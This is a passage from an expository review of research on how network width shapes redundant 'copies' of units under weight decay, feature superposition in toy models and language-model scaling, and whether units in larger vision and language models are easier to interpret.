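The networks classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST digits, which the network had to label as odd or even. Doimo and colleagues found a critical subset size for each task, above which almost any random subset could do the work of the whole layer:

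| Task | Units in the layer | Critical subset size | Copies in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

The last column gives the number of copies as the layer's width divided by the critical size, a rule from Doimo (2025), *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. The critical size is not a sharp threshold. Elsewhere in their paper, Doimo and colleagues put it at 64 units for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100.

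A subset counts as a copy, or clone, if it has three signatures:

- It classifies the training images almost perfectly on its own.
- A linear map from its activity reproduces the activity of the full layer almost exactly.
- The small errors that this map leaves behind are uncorrelated from one unit to another, as independent noise would be.

Below the critical size, the errors were larger and correlated because the subset lacked features that several of the other units shared. Above it, the correlation fell almost to zero. Subsets above the critical size also had about the same test error as full networks trained at the same width as the subset. For example, 200 units taken at random from the 512-unit CIFAR-10 layer did about as well as a network trained with only 200 units in its last layer.

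A copy here means a group of units that together carry all of the layer's information, even if no two units are alike. Suppose a layer's activity depends on two quantities, *u* and *v*, and its four units compute *u* + *v*, *u* − *v*, 2*u* + *v* and *u* + 3*v*. No unit is a multiple of another, but any two are enough to work out *u* and *v*, and so the other two units. The layer therefore contains two complete copies of its information without any duplicate units. Doimo and colleagues estimated that the activity in their widest layers varied in only about 2 ways for the digits, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100, far fewer than the number of units. Their results show that groups of units are interchangeable, which is a weaker finding than the unit-by-unit duplication in the teacher experiments.

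### Why copies reduce the error

Copies could make a network more accurate because averaging their predictions reduces noise. If the noise in each copy's prediction is independent, averaging divides its typical size by the square root of the number of copies, so four copies cut it to 1/2 and 16 cut it to 1/4. A classifier's output layer does this averaging automatically because it adds up the contributions of all its units.

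Doimo and colleagues measured each network's excess error, which is its test error minus that of a committee of 20 of the widest networks. The committee's combined predictions have much less noise. In wide enough networks, the excess error fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of width. At that rate, an excess error of 2 percentage points in a layer of 100 units would fall to 1 point at 400 units and 0.5 at 1,600.

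The third signature matters because this only works if the noise is independent. If the noise in any two copies had a correlation of 0.25, averaging 16 copies would only reduce its size from 1 to 0.54, and adding more copies could never bring it below 0.5.

Averaging should reduce the excess error, but not clearly at the square-root rate. Noise turns some right answers into wrong ones, but for images near the boundary between two classes it also turns some wrong answers into right ones. If the two effects nearly balance, the excess error depends on the square of the noise, which is inversely proportional to the number of copies. The squared error in the teacher experiments fell at this faster rate, halving with each doubling of width. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work that found the faster rate for classification error in networks trained without weight decay, and suggest weight decay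 may explain the difference. Their evidence for the square-root rate comes from a limited range, since the widest CIFAR layers were only about five times the critical size.

Accuracy gains from widening were modest at these widths. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of the whole network, which took the last layer from 256 to 512 units, raised accuracy from 95.9% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-100, going from 512 to 1,024 units in the last layer raised it from 80.8% to 81.9%.

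### When copies form

Copies required weight decay as well as zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the errors left by the linear map stayed correlated throughout training, and the excess error of random subsets no longer followed the square-root rule. A second architecture gave the same result.

With weight decay, the copies formed in two stages. Until about epoch 160 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the errors left by the linear map became steadily less correlated. The full network reached zero training error at about that time. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error, and the network's test error improved slightly. The learning rate was also falling along a cosine curve, and would have been about a tenth of its starting value by epoch 160 and a fortieth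 by epoch 180. Smaller steps make the weights fluctuate less, so the late improvement in the subsets might be due as much to the falling learning rate as to the full network reaching zero training error.

The width of the whole network mattered more than the width of the last layer. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network, its test error did not improve. When they widened the other layers and held the last one at 128 channels, copies still appeared, and 16 random units were enough to fit the training images almost perfectly, compared with about 350 in the same architecture without that restriction.

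ImageNet was the only task on which copies did not form, and even the widest network never reached zero training error there. A linear map from half of that network's 8,192 final units could not reproduce the full layer accurately, and its errors stayed correlated. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer was too narrow to represent everything relevant more than once. That is plausible, but these networks also had less than a tenth of the weight decay used on CIFAR-10, so the experiment changed both supposed conditions for copying at once. Accuracy still rose from 67.0% for the narrowest network to 79.5% for the widest, so a network can benefit substantially from width without forming copies.

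A possible reason for the role of weight decay comes from Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and large starting weights. In their main experiment, 200 units learned a simple curve from four data points, in three stages:

1. The network fitted the data within about 450 epochs, while the units' incoming weights still pointed in many directions.
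2. Weight decay shrank the weights until about epoch 16,000. This constant shrinking kept the predictions slightly off target, and the small remaining error acted as a force that turned the units towards a few preferred directions. The force grew as the weights shrank.
3. The sizes of the weights settled, and the units gathered into tight groups that each shared a direction.

Units that share a direction have proportional outputs, so each group acts as a single unit. Without weight decay, the units can stop changing direction once the network has fitted the data, because no error remains. This fits the finding that the copies in Doimo's networks required weight decay and continued to improve after the networks had learned the training images. The match is imperfect, because the correlations in those networks began falling long before that point. Xu and colleagues also saw weights align in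 a small transformer, but their theory covers only the simple networks.

Neural collapse could also explain this result, without any units aligning. In neural collapse, a classifier's last hidden layer comes to respond almost identically to all the training images of a class. Xu and colleagues note that other researchers have linked it to weight decay. A fully collapsed layer with ten classes has only ten patterns of activity, which vary in at most nine independent directions, so a few dozen random units could reconstruct the whole layer, however wide it was. Collapse would also explain why copies appear only after the network has learned its training images. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether individual units in these layers have proportional outputs, or by repeating the subset test in earlier layers.

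### Redundancy without weight decay

Casper and colleagues, by contrast, measured growth in redundant units even in AlexNets trained without any explicit regularization. Adding weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or altered versions of the training images made only a modest difference. This appears to contradict the result that copies require weight decay.

The contradiction arises mostly because the two papers measured different things. Casper and colleagues averaged over all layers and disregarded the last 5% of each layer's variance, while Doimo and colleagues tested only the last hidden layer and examined what a linear map failed to explain. Imagine a layer of 200 units in which 40 directions account for 95% of the variance. By Casper's measure, it has 160 redundant units, whatever the other 5% contains. If that 5% is noise, random subsets of moderate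 size may well pass Doimo's test. If it helps to distinguish cats from dogs, those subsets lose information the network uses, and the layer has no copies of that size. A layer can therefore become more redundant with width without splitting into copies.

The two sets of results also agree in one respect. Casper found that the number of redundant units grew roughly in proportion to width on ImageNet, more slowly than on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is where Doimo and colleagues found no copies.

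Units can also become copies without weight decay, as they did in the students with S-shaped units. Those students never reached zero training error either, because their labels were noisy and always new. But like Doimo's classifiers, they had already learned everything useful in their training data. Xu and colleagues list dropout and small starting weights as other ways to make units align. Small starting weights don't explain the correlated units in the AlexNets, where larger starting weights produced stronger correlations. Running the random-subset test on AlexNets trained without regularization would show whether those correlated units are copies.

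## A small model that must store more features than it has dimensions

The students and classifiers that developed copies had more units than their tasks required. Large language models, by contrast, probably have more features to learn than they have room for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very small network with fewer dimensions than features and examined what happened to each feature. Width in their model means the dimension of one vector that all the features share, not the number of neurons. This vector is much like the residual stream in a transformer.

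### The toy model

Each input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is inactive (zero) most of the time, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Because the researchers invented the features, they knew exactly what the network ought to represent, which nobody knows for photographs or text. The network compresses the list *x* into a shorter vector *h* of *m* numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

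> h = Wx
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*W* is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column is the feature's direction, so a feature with a value of 0.8 adds 0.8 times its direction to *h*. The second line uses the same directions to read the features back. It measures how far *h* points along each one, adds an adjustable constant *b* and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, averaged over many inputs:

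> loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance *Iᵢ* sets how much an error on feature *i* counts. The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, *wᵢ · wⱼ*. If the directions are at right angles, the overlap is zero and neither feature disturbs the other's readout. But *m* dimensions can hold only *m* directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a network with more than *m* features has to drop some or let their directions overlap.

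### Why overlap suits rare features

A network might have three equally important features to represent in two dimensions. It could give the first two features a dimension each and drop the third, always outputting the third's average value. It could give the first feature its own dimension and point the other two in opposite directions along the second. Or it could point all three features in directions 120 degrees apart.

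With the opposite pair, the second number in *h* is *x₂ − x₃*. If feature 2 has a value of 0.8 and feature 3 is inactive, the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into zero, so both outputs are exact. Errors occur only when both features are active. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 come out as 0.3 and 0. In the triangle, one feature with a value of 0.8 gives readouts of −0.4 for the other two, which the ReLU also turns into zero.

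This table gives the expected squared error, summed over the three features. It assumes that the features are independent and equally frequent, and that the network stores them with directions of length 1 and no added constant.

| How often each feature is active | Third feature dropped | Opposite pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.109 |
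| 10% of the time | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.000038 |

If each feature is active with probability *p*, dropping one adds roughly *p*/3 to the loss. Storing two as an opposite pair adds *p*²/3, because they interfere only when both are active. For features active 1% of the time, dropping one therefore adds about 100 times as much loss as overlapping two. This calculation assumes that features are active independently. Two features that always occurred together would be a poor choice for an opposite pair, however rare they were.

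The ReLU is essential because without it, the model would output −0.8 for the inactive feature whenever its partner had a value of 0.8, and storing the pair would produce twice as much loss as dropping one feature. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear version of the model never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

One experiment used a network with five dimensions and 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest, as a linear network would. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs, and the most important ones did so later. In another experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network used about half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity. As long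 as features greatly outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

### How the dimensions are divided

"Half a dimension" has an exact meaning. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

> Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the triangle has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. All three arrangements above use the full two dimensions, divided as 1 + 1 + 0, 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 and 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3.

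Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing this limited capacity among features. If several features share dimensions in the best solution, giving any one of them slightly more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension if, even when it nearly has one, more capacity would reduce the loss more for it than for the features that share. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss less than it would for those features.

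They solved this problem exactly for a slightly different model, which has to output a single number, the weighted sum of the squares of all the features, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The answer depends on each feature's weight in that sum, its importance *v*, and on the kurtosis *k* of the features, which is higher when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. It also depends on a threshold λ, which falls as the model gets wider:

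| Importance of the feature | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Above λ | 1 |
| Between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ | a fraction |
| Below 2λ/(k − 1) | 0 |

When *k* is at or below 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve, the middle band disappears and the model keeps only the most important features, one per dimension.

If *k* is 11, which corresponds to features that are active about 16% of the time, the fraction in the middle band is 1.25*v*/λ − 0.25. For four features with importances of 2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in two dimensions, λ is 1 and the capacities are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With a third dimension, the two middle features get one each and the last feature still gets nothing, so the extra width reduces sharing without adding features.

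The result is different if the list of features is endless, with importances of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. At a width of 100, the formula gives about 50 features their own dimension, and about 200 others share the remaining 50 dimensions. At a width of 1,000, about 500 features have their own dimension and about 2,000 share the rest. Ten times as many features have their own dimension, but they are still only 20% of the stored features. A wider model could therefore contain many more cleanly separated features and be just as mixed overall.

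Important features get their own dimension less reliably in the original ReLU model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that model on six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in a shared dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

### Overlap and error as width grows

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to study how quickly error falls as width increases. They made some features common and others rare, and used weight decay to control how many features the model stored. Strong weight decay, which encouraged copies in the image classifiers described earlier, left this model with only about as many features as dimensions (weak superposition). Reversing weight decay, so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, made the model store nearly all the features (strong superposition).

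Under weak superposition, nearly all the error comes from dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common the next-ranked features are. For example, if a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.5, the loss ideally falls as one over the square root of the width, so doubling the width reduces it by about 29%.

Under strong superposition, the error comes from overlap. When many directions of length 1 have to fit into *m* dimensions and spread out evenly, their average squared overlap is about 1/*m*:

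| Width | Average squared overlap | Typical overlap | Typical angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 84° |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 88° |

The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so a model ten times as wide has about a tenth of the loss. In the trained toy models, loss was inversely proportional to width for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, but not for very uneven ones, in which frequency fell faster than about 1/rank^1.5. At equal width, models with stronger superposition had lower loss.

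Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that scores next tokens. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as one over the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as one over the width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of this part of the loss, close to the 50% that the toy model predicts.

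The match in overlaps is weak evidence because directions chosen at random also have an average squared overlap of one over the width. The match in loss is more interesting but has other possible explanations. Liu and colleagues mention a theory in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent noise, and averaging them also makes the loss fall as one over the width. This happened in the students with S-shaped units, whose error halved with each doubling because their extra units became copies. Copying old features and separating overlapping ones are opposite uses of extra capacity, but both can produce the same curve. Superposition is the better candidate for language models because the averaging theory mainly suits networks with capacity to spare, but the exponent alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

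Depth is another complication because larger models in these families usually have more layers as well as a wider stream. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited depth to shrink at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately. Shi and colleagues suggest testing more directly whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

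### From storing some features to storing all of them

Liu and colleagues used reversed weight decay to make their toy model store every feature. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) investigated when a model does this without that pressure. In their main experiment, they trained the model at many widths on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

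In narrow models, the features split into two groups, even though nothing distinguished the groups beforehand. The feature directions in one group had nearly equal lengths, while those in the other shrank almost to zero. As width increased, more features joined the first group until the model stored all 10,000.

The reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, while storing it exposes it to interference from every other active feature. If a model of width 100 stored all 10,000 features, the interference on each readout would typically be about 0.8, nearly as large as the average value of an active feature, which was 1 in these experiments. At a width of 1,000 it would be about 0.25, and the ReLU and a negative constant can remove most of that from the readouts of inactive features.

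Guo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the critical width at which the model starts to store everything. For *n* features with *E* active on average, it is proportional to *E* × ln(*n*/*E*), and the constant of proportionality works out to 1 for the activation values they used:

> critical width ≈ 50 × ln(10,000/50) = 50 × 5.3 ≈ 265

By the same formulas, a feature's own loss is the same whether the model stores it or drops it at half this width, about 132. But each stored feature also interferes with all the others, so storing every feature gives the lowest loss only once the model is twice that wide.

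The estimate of 265 is rough. Guo and colleagues treat their trained models as storing everything from a width of 350 upwards, and the formula wrongly predicts that greater variation in activation values raises the critical width. The formula is more reliable on the overall pattern, in which the number of features active at once matters much more than the total number of features. Doubling the total to 20,000 raises the estimate only from 265 to 300, while doubling the number active to 100 raises it to 461.

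The model stored more than one feature per dimension at every width tested, and this ratio peaked near the critical width. Below that width, the number of stored features grew faster than the width, so widening the model packed them more tightly. Above it, the model already stored all 10,000 features, so widening it lowered the number per dimension, from about 29 at a width of 350 to 10 at 1,000 and 2 at 5,000. Extra width can therefore increase or decrease superposition, depending on whether the model still has features to add.

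The loss fell slowly with width below the transition, but above it the loss fell roughly as one over the width, as Liu and colleagues had found. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the model stored the most common ones first and the rarest last, and it needed more width to store them all. The linear network that Huang and colleagues analyzed also added features in order of utility, but it could never store more than one feature per dimension.

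Nobody knows how many features text contains or how many are active at once, so it is hard to tell which side of the transition a language model is on. The matching loss exponent suggests that language models are past the transition, at least for tokens, but rarer and more abstract features might still be missing. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment on narrow networks trained to imitate a language model. In networks below a critical width of the same form, discarded features set a floor on the loss.

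### Mixing when there is enough room

In the toy model, features share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions. But chance differences in the starting weights can also lead one neuron to represent several features, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) call this incidental polysemanticity.

Extra width might make such accidents rarer without eliminating them. Suppose that each of 100 features is assigned to a neuron at random. In a layer of 100 neurons, about 26 would end up with two or more features. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about 5 would. Real training is less random than this, so the figures are only illustrative.

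Extra neurons can also reduce mixing when the number of weights stays the same. Widening a network normally adds both neurons and weights, so it's hard to tell which of them helped. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated the two by splitting each neuron in a trained network into two or four and dividing its input connections among the new neurons without overlap. The split duplicates some output weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights constant, and then continued training.

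In one example, a network had to decide whether at least one of eight clauses was true, where a clause was true if all four of its own inputs were on. The original network had eight neurons and the split networks had 16:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, each clause's inputs kept together | 99.4% |

Two clauses can collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. After a random split in two, a given new neuron has about a 1 in 256 chance of receiving all eight. Because the split doubles the number of neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. Random splitting also breaks up individual clauses, which probably explains why it helped less than splitting that kept each clause intact.

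Across their experiments on such formulas, Kong and colleagues found that splitting raised the features' total capacity, calculated as in Scherlis and colleagues' work. It also made the neurons' weights less alike in nearly every case. Accuracy rose along with both changes. Splitting also improved image classifiers, especially the narrowest ones. In image classifiers, dividing the inputs at random worked about as well as trying to keep related inputs together.

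Networks with as many neurons and nonzero weights but overlapping sets of inputs generally did worse, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain these gains. Some of the reduction in mixing is also built into the method, since a neuron can't respond to a clause whose inputs it never receives. An ordinary wide layer has no such restriction, so its extra neurons could end up as mixed as the original ones.

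### Dimensions and neurons

The toy model's width is the dimension of a shared vector, and the individual numbers in that vector have no special role. As in the earlier example of two rotated features, rotating all the feature directions together changes which features affect each number, but not the overlaps between features or the loss. The model therefore can't predict how many features an individual neuron will respond to.

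Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for dimensions that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a ReLU to each one separately. They also trained a small network with a hidden layer of such neurons to output the absolute value of each feature. As Shi and colleagues explain, a separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared its neurons among them instead, so a shortage of neurons can lead to polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature.

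How much neurons mix features depends on more than width. Scherlis and colleagues point out that when features form small separate groups, such as opposite pairs, the neurons can line up with the groups, so each responds to only a few features. In their squaring model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and every neuron involved mixes many of them. So two layers of equal width could store the same number of features and still look very different to someone examining one neuron at a time.

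Researchers have since applied the capacity account to neurons that recur across language models, but they still disagree about how much superposition occurs in language-model neurons. Doubling the width of a transformer's residual stream from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions usually also doubles each neuron layer from 4,000 to 8,000 neurons. The toy model's predictions about overlap apply to the residual stream and don't specify what the 4,000 new neurons in each layer will do.

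## Whether units in larger vision models are easier to understand

People can judge what a unit in an image network responds to by looking at the pictures that activate it. Casper and colleagues used the smoothness of generated images as a stand-in for that judgment and found no consistent difference between thin and wide networks.

Bigger networks could be easier to understand for two reasons. With more units, a network has less need to overlap its features. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more of the features people use. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea with human participants.

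### A guessing task with nine networks

For each unit, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one of each kind, and had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, and networks of the same design trained on 1 million or 400 million images. The researchers picked 84 random units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

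Every network scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Larger models and larger training sets did not improve scores. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Scores were lower when the reference pictures were synthetic images generated to activate the unit.

The test could easily have missed a benefit of 3 or 4 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of 10 points. In their pilot, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across units, so the difference between two networks' averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

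The scores also have different baselines, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) show in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored the 50% expected from guessing, but they got 60% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer, probably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating ones. In the original test, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer's score was therefore about 27 points above its baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

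The 80% figure also covers very little of what a unit does. The photographs for each unit came from the 200 that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least, out of about 1.28 million. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, around rank 12,800. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images they fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the original test weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder test.

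Colin and colleagues avoided the elimination problem by asking participants to click on the part of a new photograph where a feature appears, and to describe the feature in words. They tested features found by sparse autoencoders, not individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of many directions, with only a few active at once.

The study compared two vision transformers of different widths, ViT-S and ViT-B, both trained on labelled images. ViT-B passes vectors of 768 dimensions between layers, compared with 384 for ViT-S. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, ViT-B scored 86 and ViT-S scored 80.3. People's descriptions matched the pictures equally well for both. Four other transformers as wide as ViT-B, trained by different methods, scored between 71 and 80 on the clicking task, so the training method made more difference than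 doubling the width.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) instead used DreamSim, a program that rates how alike two pictures look. Its developers tuned it to match human judgments.

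The program has to solve the same task. Write *s*(*q*, *E*) for the average similarity between a new photograph *q* and a set of nine reference photographs *E*. A plus sign marks the strongly activating photographs and a minus sign the weakly activating ones:

> g = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]
>
> probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αg))

Suppose the strongly activating photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the other photograph has averages of 0.35 and 0.40. Then *g* is (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.40) = 0.35. The probability is 50% when *g* is zero and approaches 100% as *g* grows. The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had already rated. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

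These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. Random variation in the human answers limits the correlation for any measure to about 0.82. In a stricter test, the researchers used the program to find the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 among those nobody had rated, and recruited 236 people to rate them. People did best on the units the program had scored as easy and worst on the ones it had scored as hard.

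The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6.

Another experiment suggests that size need not be the cause. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then fell as the network became more accurate, although its size never changed. They suggest that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaced them with more complicated ones.

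Within networks, wider layers tended to score higher for interpretability. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between score and relative width was 0.94, but Zimmermann and colleagues calculated it from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides most of the variation. Depth might also explain some of the correlation, because later layers in image classifiers are usually wider and scores rose with depth through most of the network. The researchers treat the result as a hint that widening layers makes a network easier to interpret, and the evidence supports little more than that.

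Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every network, while the networks with the most varied scores also had a second group of units that scored only slightly above chance. A larger network can therefore have a lower average score and still contain many more units that are easy to understand. Averages may also combine opposite trends, since *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that neurons recurring across independently trained models become more selective with scale, while the rest remain less selective.

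### Coarse units that divide

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, worked with Olah on the InceptionV1 circuits and helped make its cat-and-car neuron a standard example of polysemanticity. He now thinks they misread that neuron. He calls the new work an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and its claims about vision rest largely on his own reading of what neurons respond to. The human and automated scores come from conference papers with released data or code.

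Cammarata retrained versions of InceptionV1 with a modified architecture, across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that they were broadly understandable at every size. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. In a larger version, several neurons replace it, each responding to a more specific kind. Specialization in this sense means that a small network's units respond to broad categories without mixing unrelated things.

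The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes a more extreme test in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so all the information had to pass through those 10 neurons. He found that each neuron covered a wider but coherent range of features, rather than the unrelated mix that would be expected if lack of space makes networks pack unrelated features together. One neuron responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

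This result contradicts the toy model of superposition less directly than it might seem, because the toy model's features are independent and training rewards the model for reproducing each of them. Curves at neighbouring angles look alike, and later layers can still use a signal that means "a curve at some angle", so merging features for those curves loses less than merging a curve feature with a fur feature. The result also fits the theorem of Huang and colleagues, in which a narrow layer keeps the features with the highest utility. A general curve feature would probably have a higher utility than a feature for any single angle.

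Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers of the original InceptionV1 to its architecture. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. With later improvements in network design and the same model size and training data, he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. When he retrains the original design, its late layers are still messy.

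He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Leiphone, fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. For other apparent mixtures, Cammarata proposes that a neuron first responds to one feature and then, in steps, to related ones. In one of Leiphone's examples, a neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

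That explanation is hard to test after the fact, because a chain of plausible steps can link almost any two things. It would be more convincing if someone could predict a neuron's next step. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

### Why the findings differ

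Cammarata's experiment is a better test of size than the earlier studies because he varied the size of one basic design over a 300-fold range. The nine networks in the human test covered a 13-fold range and also differed in design. But the earlier studies have better measurements. Cammarata knew which network he was looking at and what he hoped to find, while the participants in the human test had to make predictions that could be wrong.

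The findings conflict most on the effect of network design. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found more than 99% of last-layer neurons readable in modern networks such as ConvNeXt. In the 2023 human test, ConvNeXt did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which is known for its unreadable late layers. The results may differ partly because the studies examined different units. Cammarata's figure covers only the last layer, while the 2023 test drew random units from throughout the networks, except in GoogLeNet, where it used only units from the ends of blocks. In most of the other networks, the test also included normalization layers, which rescale activity and which scored below convolutional layers in the automated study.

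How easy a neuron is to understand also depends on the range of activations examined. The 200 photographs that activate a neuron most strongly could look consistent while those that activate it less look mixed, and neurons like this would give the old GoogLeNet a high score in the human test. Cammarata argues that the mix usually consists of related things. Both he and the participants could be right about the same neuron. Someone who has followed it from flowers to broccoli may find the link reasonable, but a person shown nine pictures of flowers is unlikely to guess that broccoli comes next.

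A unit that detected only V shapes would also do badly on the automated score. The photographs that activate it most might show cats, cars and flames, and DreamSim would probably rate them as dissimilar because it compares whole pictures. Some of the decline in scores among more accurate networks could therefore reflect units that detect something abstract rather than units that mix unrelated things. The human test has a milder version of this problem, because participants could notice the shape but might not.

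Sparse autoencoders haven't settled the matter. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders found curve detectors missing from the network's individual neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features. The splits aren't conclusive evidence against Cammarata, because an autoencoder could also split a coarse neuron into finer parts that are related. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared a layer's own units with the features from two kinds of autoencoder and found no systematic difference in the automated score.

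## Neurons that recur across language models of different sizes

Text is easier to label than images. A program can identify a file as JavaScript or a word as a verb, whereas someone has to decide whether the pictures that activate a vision unit have anything in common. Researchers can therefore check which neurons in a language model track a given property and repeat the check in models of different sizes.

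### Probing for named features

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to over 100 features in seven Pythia models. The smallest model has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. The features included the language of a passage, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as whether someone is an athlete.

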